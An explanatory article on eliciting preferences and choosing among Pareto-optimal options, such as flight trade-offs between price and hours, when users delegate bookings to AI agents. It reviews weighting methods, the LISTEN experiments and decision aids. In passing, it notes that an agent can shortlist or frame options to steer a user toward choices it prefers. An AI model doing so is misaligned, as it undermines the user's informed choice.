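# Preference elicitation and the choice among Pareto-optimal options when people delegate decisions to AI agents

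## Conflicting objectives, Pareto-optimal options and delegation

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail for someone else to decide on their behalf. It is hardest when the person wants things that conflict. For example, a traveller may want a flight that is both cheap and short, but shorter flights tend to cost more. Researchers have studied such choices for decades as multi-objective optimisation, mostly with engineers and planners in mind. AI agents, programs that use a language model to search, fill in forms and pay, now make these choices for ordinary customers. Booking.com's Lola, for instance, can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets, as Dent reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). When an agent books a flight for someone, it implicitly decides how much money that person's time is worth, even if no one has told it.

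Suppose a user (the person the agent decides for) asks for a one-way flight and says only that it should be cheap and not take too long. The agent finds five flights.

| Flight | Price (dollars) | Travel time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 |
| B | 550 | 15 |
| C | 700 | 13 |
| D | 900 | 9 |
| E | 950 | 16 |

Flight E can be ruled out because B, C and D are all cheaper and shorter. B, for example, costs 400 dollars less and is an hour shorter. Choosing among the other four is harder because the shorter flights cost more. Going from A to B, the user pays 150 dollars more to save five hours. Going from B to C costs another 150 dollars and saves only two hours, and going from C to D costs another 200 dollars and saves four. The table doesn't show whether four hours are worth 200 dollars to this user.

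### Dominance, the Pareto front and utility

The objectives here are price and travel time. An objective is a measurable quantity that the user wants higher or lower, so defining one requires choosing a metric. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of methods that help people explore the results of multi-objective optimisation, gives the example of someone who wants less pollution and must pick a measure such as the density of fine particles in the air. For the traveller, hours in transit are a proxy for tiredness and lost time.

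Write fᵢ(x) for the value of option x on objective i, and suppose that the user wants every objective low (a quantity the user wants high, such as comfort, enters with a minus sign). Option x dominates option y when

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every objective i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one objective j.

An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that the Pareto-optimal options reach. In the example, A, B, C and D are Pareto-optimal, and the front consists of the four points (400, 20), (550, 15), (700, 13) and (900, 9). If a second airline also sold a 15-hour ticket for 550 dollars, there would be five Pareto-optimal options but still four points. Moving from one point on the front to another improves one objective and worsens another, so choosing among them requires information about preferences, as Boresta, Giovannelli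 and colleagues note in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026).

That information comes from a utility function, which turns an option's objective values into one number expressing how much the user wants it. Each of the four flights is best under some reasonable utility function. Suppose the user treats each hour of travel as a fixed loss in dollars, so that an option's utility falls as the sum of the ticket price and the total loss for travel time rises. At 20 dollars an hour, the sum is 800 for A, 850 for B, 960 for C and 1,080 for D, so A is best. At 40 dollars an hour, B is best, with a sum of 1,150, and at 100 dollars an hour, D is best, with 1,800. C is best for a user who must arrive within fourteen hours and otherwise wants the cheapest ticket.

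Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a utility function ranks every option against every other, while the objective values alone give only a partial ordering. A and D, for instance, are unranked without a utility function. Dominance is useful because it requires so little knowledge of the user. If utility rises whenever an option improves on one objective and loses on none, then E scores below B, whatever the rest of the function looks like.

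That argument depends on the list of objectives being complete. If E stops for an afternoon in the city where the user's sister lives, the table leaves out something the user cares about, and E may belong on the front after all. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls traffic and treats pollution across a city as one objective. Someone then sees on a map that pollution is high around a school and has to split the objective in two.

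A poor search can also put E back among the Pareto-optimal options, because Pareto-optimality depends on which options are compared. If the agent had found only A and E, E would have been Pareto-optimal, since it is four hours shorter than A. The user would then be weighing a flight dominated by B, which was on sale somewhere the agent had not looked, and could not tell from the agent's answer alone that a better one existed.

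The agent can't avoid this question by picking a balanced option, because balance has no single meaning. One rule is to scale each objective so that the best value among A to D is 0 and the worst is 1, then add the two. B then has the lowest total (about 0.85, against 0.96 for C and 1 for both A and D). Another rule is to multiply price by hours, which gives A the lowest score. Both rules look neutral, but they result in different trade-offs for the user, and neither uses any information about the user.

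Choosing among four candidates with two objectives is also relatively easy. According to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of candidates, while most problems need only a few final solutions and often just one.

### Items, plans and policies

An option may be a whole plan rather than a single item such as a ticket, and price and travel time then apply to the plan as a whole. A flight that costs more and takes longer than another can still be part of the best itinerary if it lands in time for the last train.

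An option can also be a policy, which is a rule that specifies what the agent will do in each situation, or the probability of each action. For example, a user who flies every month might delegate all the bookings at once, and the choice is then between ways of booking. To compare policies, Hayes and colleagues compute the total that each policy yields on average for each objective, with later amounts counting somewhat less. One policy dominates another when these averages meet the same two conditions that held between B and E.

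When an agent makes a repeated decision rather than buying a single ticket, the right quantity to maximise depends on whether utility applies to each outcome or to their average. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter should maximise the utility of the average outcome, u(E[z]), where z is the objective values on a given day and E is the average over days. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day counts separately, and the commuter should maximise the average of the daily utilities, E[u(z)]. Suppose one route takes 40 minutes every day, while another takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, for an average of 32. If both commuters have 45 minutes to get to work, the one with the flexible employer is better off on the variable route. The other would pay a fine every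 week on that route and should take the steady one. The two quantities are equal when utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, but they can differ when there is a deadline. Someone who delegates a policy therefore needs to tell the agent both how to trade time against money and whether that trade-off should hold on every trip or only over the year.

### What delegation adds

Ordinary decision support leaves the action to the user. For example, a comparison site sorts flights, and the user picks one and pays. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes how an agent with access to the user's accounts can read information, compare alternatives, fill in forms and coordinate several steps, always under authority derived from the account holder. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that the user also hands over a good deal of discretion, because people give short,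 underspecified instructions. The agent must interpret the task, decide how to carry it out, and decide how to report what it did. Delegation here means this transfer of both authority and discretion.

In the flight example, the agent may search, shortlist, choose and book, and it can make a trade-off at any of these stages. An agent that shows the user only B and C has already ruled out 20 hours of travel and a 900-dollar fare on the user's behalf. If the user then picks B, the choice is real but made from fewer options than it seems. Some flights may also be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the user. United Airlines is blocking unauthorised outside agents from booking its seats, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*, so an agent could find the ideal United flight and be unable to book it.

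Asking for approval before payment helps with part of this. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a live booking in which an agent searched for a flight, the customer confirmed the flight and fare, and only then did the agent pay. The payment would not have gone ahead if its details had not matched what the customer approved. This check protects the customer from an agent that buys something else, but not from a bad recommendation, because a customer who had never seen B could approve E and the payment would still go through.

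In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose motives differ from the principal's and who may withhold information. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a similar mismatch can arise when a system pursues an imperfect or incomplete objective. An agent that faithfully minimises price, for example, will book A for a user who would gladly have paid for D. The paper also lists features of a task that affect how to delegate it, including reversibility (whether anyone can undo the result) and subjectivity (whether success is a matter of preference). Buying a non-refundable ticket is hard to reverse, and the choice among A to D is subjective almost by definition. Tomašev and colleagues expect that highly subjective tasks will typically require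 a human to specify the values and give feedback along the way.

Users may not notice when an agent makes a bad choice for them. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of delegation failure, and the failures that participants rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These ratings are impressions, and the list of failures came from Reddit communities where coding is a major topic, so the finding applies only loosely to travel. Still, a wrong trade-off could easily go unnoticed, because a user whose ticket is valid and whose plane leaves on time may never learn about a flight they would have liked better.

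Delegation can be partial, with the agent doing all of the searching and the user making the choice. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents in everyday life and work, judged separately how much of the work an agent should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions.

### Four views of who fixes the trade-off

There are four main views of how the user's preferences should enter into the choice among flights A to D. The first is that the user should state the trade-off before the agent starts, for example that saving an hour is worth 40 dollars, and the agent should find the best option under it. The second is that the agent should compute the Pareto-optimal options and present them to the user, who then chooses. The third is that the trade-off should take shape during the search, with the agent proposing candidates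 and the user reacting until one is satisfactory. The fourth is that the agent should infer the trade-off from the user's answers, past choices or general description of what matters, and then choose by itself.

The optimisation literature calls the first three a priori, a posteriori and interactive methods. Boresta and colleagues define them by when preference information enters the process. Inference by the agent fits awkwardly into this scheme because it differs from the others in who makes the final choice. LISTEN, one of several recent systems that Ceyhan reviews in *ParetoChat* (2026), is an example. In its exam-scheduling trial, a large set of finished schedules existed before any selection began, which makes the method a posteriori, but a language model made the selection using a description of the person's priorities.

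Advocates of all four can accept the same definitions of dominance and the Pareto front, but they disagree about what people and agents are like. Stating a trade-off in advance makes sense if people can put their preferences into a form a program can use, but some researchers think people convey them better by choosing between concrete options. It also assumes that the preferences exist before people see the options. Research on preference construction, which *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* cites, suggests people often work out what they want only when they face the choice, and in that case the figure of 40 dollars an hour is a guess. Even a good figure may stop being accurate when circumstances change. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who has an important meeting that day or company on the journey. An agent that learned someone's preferences a year ago may therefore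 be wrong about what they want now.

The user's preferences may also be incomplete, so that neither B nor D is better and the two are not equally good either. More questions would not help then, and it is unclear what would make an agent's own choice between them correct. Even a perfectly clear trade-off helps the user only if the agent follows it when booking. A user who inspects every option to guard against these failures loses much of the time that delegating was meant to save.

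## Stating the trade-off before the agent acts

A user can state the trade-off in one sentence by telling the agent that an hour of travel is worth 40 dollars. At that rate B is the best flight, and the agent books it without further input. The agent also does less work, because it can search for one best flight instead of computing the whole Pareto front. Ceyhan describes combining the objectives in advance as common in practice and convenient for optimisation software.

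The agent can also work without stopping to consult the user. This matters if the last seat at 550 dollars might sell while the user is asleep. It matters more to someone who delegates a year of monthly bookings and doesn't want to discuss each one.

The best argument for this view is that other people can check the result. The rule exists before the agent has seen any flights, so anyone with the list can redo the sum. If the agent books D for this user, the booking is a mistake, because D totals 1,260 dollars and B totals 1,150. An agent whose maker earns a commission on D would have trouble hiding the mistake. The British government values the same property in public decisions. According to its guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, including the weighted analysis in a business case gives reviewers a transparent record of the evidence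 and assumptions. An agent that infers the trade-off can also write it down, but then the user has to check the trade-off as well as the booking.

All of this assumes that the user can put the trade-off into a form the agent can apply.

### Four forms of instruction

To look for a best flight, the agent needs a single quantity by which to compare flights. Turning several objectives into one quantity is called scalarisation, and there are several ways to do it.

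The most common is the weighted sum. The agent picks the option x that minimises

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x),

where the weights w₁ to wₘ are positive numbers. The result is always Pareto-optimal, because any option that dominated it would have a lower sum. With two objectives only the ratio of the weights matters, so for the flights the formula reduces to the sum used earlier, price + v × hours, where v is the dollar value of an hour. A wins when v is below 30, since moving from A to B costs 150 dollars and saves five hours. B wins from 30 to about 58. Above that D wins, because it saves six hours over B for 350 dollars.

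No value of v makes C the best option. C is better than B only if two hours are worth more than 150 dollars (v above 75), and better than D only if four hours are worth less than 200 dollars (v below 50).

A user can instead rank the objectives by priority, which is called lexicographic optimisation. The agent minimises the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. "Price first" leads to A and "time first" leads to D. People often use such phrases, but few mean them literally. If a six-hour flight went on sale for 401 dollars, an agent following "price first" would still book 20 hours of travel to save a dollar.

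Hard limits are a third form. The agent minimises one objective and keeps the others within bounds:

minimise fₖ(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ for every other objective i.

This is called the epsilon-constraint method, after the bounds εᵢ (epsilon). "The cheapest flight under 14 hours", the wish that made C the best flight earlier, is an example. The user can reach any of the four flights by changing the limit. For example, a maximum of 16 hours gives B, and one of 10 hours gives D. No flight meets a maximum of eight hours, but a user who sets the limit before seeing the flights can't know that. A limit also excludes flights that miss it only slightly. The 14-hour rule would exclude a flight of 14 hours and 10 minutes even if it cost 450 dollars.

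The last form, the weighted Chebyshev distance, starts from an ideal point that combines the best available value on each objective. Here that is a flight for 400 dollars taking nine hours, which doesn't exist. The agent measures how far each real flight falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each gap by a weight, and picks the flight whose largest weighted gap is smallest:

minimise the largest of wᵢ × (fᵢ(x) − zᵢ) / rᵢ over all objectives i,

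where zᵢ is the ideal value and rᵢ is the range between the best and worst values among the Pareto-optimal options (500 dollars and 11 hours). The table uses a weight of 0.4 for price and 0.6 for time.

| Flight | Weighted price gap | Weighted time gap | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The agent selects C, and would do so with any time weight between about 0.53 and 0.73. If it added the two gaps instead of taking the larger, it would select D with the same weights.

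A theorem in *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) explains why the Chebyshev rule can reach C. An option solves the weighted Chebyshev problem for some choice of weights if and only if it is weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other option is better on every objective. The rule can therefore return an option that another one dominates, as *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) notes. Suppose another airline sold a flight for 700 dollars that took 13 hours and 15 minutes. Its largest gap would be 0.24, the same as C's, so the rule would score the two equally even though C is shorter for the same money. The usual fix, which Ceyhan includes, is to add a small multiple of the weighted sum to break such ties.

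### Why a weighted sum misses some options

On a graph of price against hours, the straight line from B to D passes through 667 dollars at 13 hours. C costs 700 dollars, so it lies above the line. A weighted sum gives the same score to all points on a straight line whose slope depends on v. Whatever the value of v, some other flight scores better than C. Optimisation researchers call options like C unsupported. If C cost 650 dollars, it would lie below the line and score best for any v between 50 and 62.50.

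The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states the general result. If the Pareto front is convex, meaning that it bulges towards the ideal point when objectives are minimized, some set of weights leads to each Pareto-optimal option, except in unusual cases where the exchange rate between objectives is unbounded. If the front bulges the other way, a weighted sum can select only the options at its ends. The book gives the example of a rectangular enclosure that should have a large area and a short fence. Every square is Pareto-optimal, but with equal weights the weighted sum has no best answer, because a large enough square beats any given one. With a cap on the fence length, the answer would be either the largest square allowed or no enclosure.

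Such shapes occur in practice. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compares scalarisations for deciding where to place material in a structure, and reports that how well a weighted sum covers the front depends strongly on the front's shape. Nobody knows that shape in advance. The paper recommends evenly spaced weights for convex fronts or for a first look.

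A user who values every hour equally loses nothing by this, because C is never their best flight. The weighted sum doesn't work for users who value some hours more than others, such as someone with a deadline. They can still use it if they first convert each objective into a measure of satisfaction. The textbook's example is a car buyer for whom speed beyond about 180 km/h adds almost nothing. A traveller could count the first 14 hours at 40 dollars each and any further hours at 150 dollars each. C then totals 1,220 dollars, compared with 1,260 for both B and D. But the traveller has to supply three numbers instead of one.

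Adding up scores also assumes that the trade-off between two objectives doesn't depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives "it depends" as an answer that, in practice, signals this assumption is wrong when people are asked for a judgement. For example, if a traveller would pay to shorten a daytime flight but not one they can sleep through, no fixed value of v describes what they want.

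### Why weights are hard to give

Suppose the user says that price and time matter equally, and the agent gives both a weight of 0.5. If it measures time in hours, an hour counts as much as a dollar and A ranks first. If it measures time in minutes, an hour counts as much as 60 dollars and D ranks first.

Dividing each objective by its range removes the problem of units but makes the trade-off depend on which options are available. Equal weights then lead to B, as before, and make an hour worth about 45 dollars. If a seven-hour flight for 2,400 dollars is added, the ranges become 2,000 dollars and 13 hours, equal weights make an hour worth about 154 dollars, and D wins, even though the user's wishes haven't changed and nobody wanted the new flight. To keep the old trade-off, the user would have had to raise the weight on price from 50 to 77 per cent.

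People don't make this correction well. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that, with both methods they tested, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. On their range sensitivity index, where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, Monat reports an average of 0.34 for their results in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009). By Monat's account, an earlier study by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the ranges made almost no difference to how college students weighted the attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant.

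How the question is asked matters a great deal. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range of values, and Monat gives the index of range sensitivity as 0.12. When they compared specific improvements or trade-offs, the index rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. According to Monat, Fischer's explanation is that people asked about importance in general supply their own context. Someone who says that price matters most may be thinking of fares in general rather than these four flights.

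Swing weighting builds on this finding. The user imagines a flight with the worst value on every objective, 900 dollars and 20 hours, and says whether they would first improve the price, from 900 to 400 dollars, or the time, from 20 hours to nine. That improvement scores 100, and the user rates the other against it. Suppose the user picks time and gives the price improvement 80. Saving 11 hours is then worth 100 points and saving 500 dollars is worth 80, so an hour is worth about 57 dollars and B wins. If the user had said 75 instead, an hour would be worth about 61 dollars and D would win. Few people could say with confidence whether their rating is 75 or 80. Analysts following the British guidance therefore vary the weights to see whether the ranking holds. In the guidance's example, raising one weight from 50 to 60 per cent and lowering two others changes the winner.

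Monat doubts that swing weighting adjusts the weights enough. He imagines a buyer who puts 70 per cent of the weight on price and is choosing among three cars priced between 15,900 and 16,100 dollars. The most expensive car is better on everything else. Stretching the 200-dollar difference over the whole price scale makes the cheapest car win easily, and it still wins narrowly when the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62, which is what Fischer found for swing weighting. Monat proposes a scale that doesn't depend on the options. Buyers name a price they would consider excellent and one they would consider terrible, then weight by importance as usual.

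Monat tried swing weights and his own scales on 42 students and staff, using similar cars. Almost everyone's answers put the best car first under either method. With swing weights, however, six people's answers ranked the cheapest car above one that cost 100 dollars more and was at least as good on everything else, while nobody's did with his scales. The test favours his method somewhat, since he chose cases where an important attribute hardly varied, and he decided which ranking was correct, even though it isn't an error for a buyer to prefer keeping the 100 dollars.

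Still, both methods improve on a statement like "price matters most" because they tie the weight to definite amounts. When there are two objectives and one is money, the user can do this directly, for example by saying how many dollars an hour is worth. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much of one objective makes up for a loss on another, and lists twelve mistakes that people often make in stating one. Fischer also found that trade-off questions lead people to put more weight on their most important attribute than the other methods do. An agent that asks for dollars per hour can therefore use the answer, but the answer may be biased.

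### Instructions in ordinary language

Most people who delegate a booking will write a message without thinking about weights. A language model can turn that message into a rule for choosing among the options, or apply the message to the options directly. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on lists of finished options.

In LISTEN-U, the model proposes a weight for each attribute based on the user's message. Ordinary code scales all attributes from 0 to 1, computes the weighted sum for every option and picks the highest. The model then receives the winner's actual values, along with non-numerical details such as a brand name or product description. It critiques the choice against the user's message and proposes new weights, and the cycle repeats. Ceyhan's system, ParetoChat, also translates messages into scalarisations, but it waits for the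 user's reaction between rounds.

LISTEN-T gives the model random batches of options, one at a time. The model picks the option in each batch that best fits the message, then chooses among those picks in a final round. The method uses no weights. In the main experiments, each procedure had 25 rounds, and LISTEN-T used batches of 32 options.

For each test problem, one person with experience of the task wrote the instructions and then ranked the best options by hand. Jovine and colleagues scored each method by where its choice stood in that ranking. They also measured how well weighted sums suit each problem using what they call concordance, the share of 10,000 random sets of weights for which the winner was an option the person had ranked.

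| Problem | Options | Options ranked by hand | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam schedules | 4,938 | 11 | 0.0015 |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.0025 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.055 |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.336 |

The instructions help explain the low scores. The Chicago traveller sets a maximum of 400 dollars and a departure window, strongly prefers a direct flight, and wants the cheapest flight that meets all the criteria. The exam instructions allow at most one direct conflict, then list three tiers of goals, with each tier breaking ties in the one above. These are hard limits and lexicographic priorities, which LISTEN-U has to express as a weighted sum. But concordance probably exaggerates the difficulty. The random weights can be negative, so many of the 10,000 sets reward a higher price or more exam clashes, which no sensible reader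 of the message would do.

Both procedures generally did better than picking at random, weighting every numerical attribute equally, or giving the model the whole list at once. LISTEN-U was clearly the best method where concordance was high but could do badly where it was low. To test this link, Jovine and colleagues rewrote the headphone instructions without strict requirements, changing "must have" to "prefer". Concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244 and LISTEN-U improved significantly, while LISTEN-T performed about the same on both versions. The rewrite also changed some of the wishes (the new shopper doesn't care about price), so the softer wording may not explain the whole gain.

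LISTEN-T was the steadier of the two, but it can miss the best option however well the model reads the message. Its 24 preliminary batches of 32 cover at most 768 options, less than a sixth of the exam schedules. In most runs, the batches didn't include the schedule that the expert liked best.

It is less clear how much the user's message contributed. Jovine and colleagues reran the procedures without it, leaving only the model's assigned role and the definitions of the attributes. With Llama 3.3 70B, the message improved LISTEN-T on all four problems and usually improved LISTEN-U. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, results with and without the message overlapped in most cases. Jovine and colleagues suggest that Flash-Lite, a small model built for efficiency, may make poor use of the text, and that a stronger model might do better. But a model that chooses about as well without the message must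 be relying on a general idea of what travellers and shoppers want. That works for people with ordinary tastes but would fail people with unusual tastes, who most need to give instructions.

Human readers had trouble with the messages too. Jovine and colleagues gave the same messages to people who had not written them, along with tools to filter and sort the options. Some picked options near the top of the writer's ranking, but many chose one that the writer had not ranked at all. There were only four results per problem, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The messages were long and careful, far more detailed than "cheap and not too long", but readers could still disagree about which option the writer wanted.

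## Computing the options and leaving the choice to the person

If the user picks the flight, the agent doesn't have to guess which trade-off their message implies. On the second view, the agent finds A, B, C and D, discards E and shows the user the rest. The user gives no weights, so the problems with units and ranges don't come up. They can also pick C, which no fixed dollar value of an hour would select, and they don't have to explain why.

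This leaves the value judgement to the user. They decide whether saving four hours by going from C to D is worth 200 dollars, without having to decide in the abstract what an hour is worth. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* contrasts this with optimising one combined score, where the user typically learns only the winner's score and can't compare its price or hours with those of other options. The survey also argues that the more complex a problem is, the less likely people are to be able to state even rough preferences in advance.

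The set also stays useful if the user changes their mind. Suppose they pick B on Monday and learn on Tuesday that they have a meeting soon after landing. D is already on the list, and they can switch to it if its fare hasn't changed. An agent that had searched only for the best flight with time valued at 40 dollars an hour would have to search again.

### Liver allocation

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses a case with much higher stakes, deciding how far a donated liver may travel. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a chance wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and are riskier for the organ. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared ways of making this decision. By Wang's account, they used historical US registry data to simulate hundreds of policies from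 seven distribution schemes. One policy ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule ranks the patients for each liver automatically.

The researchers recorded what happened to the simulated patients under each policy. The results on their companion website include deaths on the waiting list and after transplant, the average distance travelled and the share of organs that went by air. They then plotted the outcomes as trade-off curves, which show the policies that others dominate, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A simulation can show how many deaths go with each level of geographic equity, but someone still has to decide, as Wang puts it, how much that equity is worth in deaths.

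A liver policy affects many people, so choosing one involves more than a single person's preferences. But policymakers choose a rule once and don't have to consider each liver, and one user could divide the work with an agent in the same way. Someone who delegates a year of monthly bookings could choose between simulated booking rules, such as one that costs 6,600 dollars and takes 180 hours over the year and another that costs 9,000 dollars and takes 120 hours. The agent could then book while the user is asleep, which removes one advantage of stating the trade-off in advance.

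Researchers have since developed the idea for other organs. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a framework that combines simulation, optimisation and machine learning so that policymakers can explore the trade-offs as they redesign the American system. Organ policy suits this approach unusually well, though, because policymakers rarely change the rules and can spend a long time studying the trade-off curves, while a traveller may spend five minutes choosing.

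### Producing the set

Once the list of flights is complete, the agent can easily find the Pareto-optimal ones. It sorts the list by price and keeps a flight only if it is shorter than every cheaper one. This removes E and leaves A, B, C and D.

When there are too many possible itineraries to list, the agent can set a hard limit on trip length and tighten it step by step. It finds the cheapest trip of any length (A, at 20 hours), then the cheapest under 20 hours (B), under 15 (C) and under 13 (D), and stops when no trip takes less than nine hours. For larger problems, researchers often use evolutionary algorithms, which alter and combine a population of candidate solutions to make new ones and favour those that no other candidate dominates. The result is usually an approximation and can miss good options.

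Good options can also drop out because of what the agent measures. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* warns that a Pareto set may be incomplete when outcomes vary and the person cares about each outcome separately, as does the commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival. If both routes cost the same, a set computed from averages would leave out the steady route this commuter needs, because the variable route is shorter on average. Counting late days as a separate objective would keep the steady route in the set.

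The opposite problem is that the Pareto set includes too many options. If 1,000 options had random, unrelated values on every objective, about 7 would be Pareto-optimal on average with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. An option can also qualify by being slightly better than the rest on one objective, however bad it is on the others. A flight that cost 399 dollars and took 60 hours would be Pareto-optimal alongside A to D, though hardly anyone would spend another 40 hours travelling to save a dollar. Wang makes this point with an extreme pair, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which almost anyone can rank immediately but which are unranked under Pareto dominance.

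### Making the set small enough to use

The simplest way to shorten the list is to let the user set limits after seeing it. A limit such as "nothing over 800 dollars" is safer at this stage than in an opening message, because the user can see that it removes option D and what D offered. The agent can also merge near-duplicates, such as two flights that differ by ten dollars and ten minutes.

When there are many options, the agent can cluster those with similar objective values and show one from each cluster. But options with similar values can still differ in ways that matter, as when one of two 15-hour flights leaves at five in the morning. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* describes a method by Ulrich that looks for clusters whose members are similar in both their objective values and the underlying decisions. Clusters that are good by one standard may be poor by the other, so Ulrich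 treats clustering as a problem with two objectives. Other researchers fit decision trees, which produce readable rules separating the solutions a person prefers from the rest.

An agent might also point out the knee of the front, the option beyond which a further gain on one objective requires a much larger sacrifice on the other. Here the knee is B, because each hour saved costs 30 dollars up to B and about 58 dollars beyond it. A common way to find the knee is to scale both objectives from 0 to 1 and take the option furthest below the straight line between the two extremes. With two objectives, this is the same as adding the scaled values with equal weights, so including the seven-hour flight for 2,400 dollars would again shift the result from B to D. An agent that highlights the knee is therefore recommending a trade-off, even if it also shows the other flights.

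Charts let the user see more of the set at once. Two objectives, such as price and hours, fit on a single plot. For more, the usual choice is a parallel coordinates plot, which gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each option as a line crossing every axis at its value. These plots become hard to read with a few hundred options. Another approach is to draw a scatter plot for each pair of objectives, but this takes 10 plots for five objectives and 21 for seven, and the user has to find the same option in all of them. Some methods compress many objectives into two or three dimensions, but they distort the shape of the set. Interactive tools such as PAVED and Parasol let people hide axes and pick out subsets. According to the survey, recent interactive tools still don't guide people to the parts worth looking at, and most visualisations are meant for experts.

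For an ordinary customer, a few sentences may work better than a chart. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) developed an early method for explaining the plans of a robot that must reach its destination quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people. For each objective, their program looks for a Pareto-optimal alternative that beats the chosen plan on it. The program then fills in a template with what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and a statement that the gain isn't worth the loss. For flight B, the explanation would be that D saves six hours for another 350 dollars, and that A saves 150 dollars but takes five hours longer. These two comparisons give the user most of the information they need. The statement that D "isn't worth it" adds only the agent's opinion, based on weights that someone set beforehand.

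Explaining a policy is harder because two booking rules can have similar totals but behave differently. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tried to identify which behaviours produce a trade-off. They recorded simulated robots acting with different weights on their objectives, cut the recordings into short segments and grouped similar ones. Then they retrained the robot, leaving out one group at a time. If leaving out a group improves one objective and worsens another, the behaviour in that group helps produce the trade-off. For instance, long leaps make one robot faster but use more energy. They tested the method on three simulated robots, so whether such explanations help a person choose is still unknown.

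All of these aids shape what the user notices, and an agent can also use them to favour the options it prefers.

### How well people choose from a set

*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* found few systematic studies of who chooses among Pareto-optimal options and what help they need, and noted that much of the work rests on researchers' own assumptions. One exception it cites is an experiment by Dy and colleagues (2022), which compared four common chart types and found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once.

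In a more recent experiment, *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested something close to this with people who were bargaining. Each of the 32 participants negotiated a rental agreement with GPT-4, which played the landlord. They negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues, such as which utilities the rent would include. Every issue had seven options, and a private table showed participants how many points each option earned them. They completed all four negotiations without help, then four more with a visual aid. The aid was a grid of issues and options, with green shading on the options that were good for the participant and likely to be acceptable to the landlord. A bar below the grid showed how close the two sides were to a deal.

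Without the aid, people did about as well with three issues as with one. Their share of the available points then fell sharply, by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d) from three to five issues and by 0.97 from five to seven. They also reported more mental demand, effort and frustration as the number of issues grew. With the aid, the number of issues made no significant difference to their points, and they reported less mental demand and effort. Their agreements were also closer to the Pareto front, with the two sides' points as the objectives. The improvement was 12.4 points with seven issues, 8.9 with five, 5.5 with three and almost nothing with one.

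Some of the improvement with the aid may come from practice, because everyone had already negotiated four times before they saw it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people who used the aid first might have applied what they learned from it in the unaided round. Giving the aid to half the participants would have avoided both problems. Practice can't explain the drop beyond three issues, because the order of the issue counts varied from person to person. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai also report in one place that the aid shortened the conversations and in another that it lengthened them.

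The task also differs from choosing a flight. Participants had a table of points showing exactly what every option was worth to them, and the hard part was working out what the landlord would accept. A traveller has no hidden opponent and no such table. The aid used the table to decide what to shade, so an agent would have to know the user's preferences before it could offer the same help with flights. People choosing a flight probably also lose track when they have to weigh five or more things together.

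Explanations might help by reducing the task to two options at a time. In *Comparative Explanations*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025) studied a program that shows a person two candidates, asks them to pick one, and updates its estimate of what they want before choosing the next pair. Their explanations compare how much each outcome and design feature matters for the two candidates, and present the differences as reasons for and against picking the first. Five expert users made ten selections with or without explanations, and those with explanations converged faster on good options.

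Faster convergence isn't always an improvement, though. The explanations are based on the program's current estimate of the user's preferences, which may be wrong after two or three answers. A user who trusts an early explanation could confirm the program's mistake. The test problem was also a standard mathematical benchmark with abstract objectives, so nobody could have preferences of their own about them.

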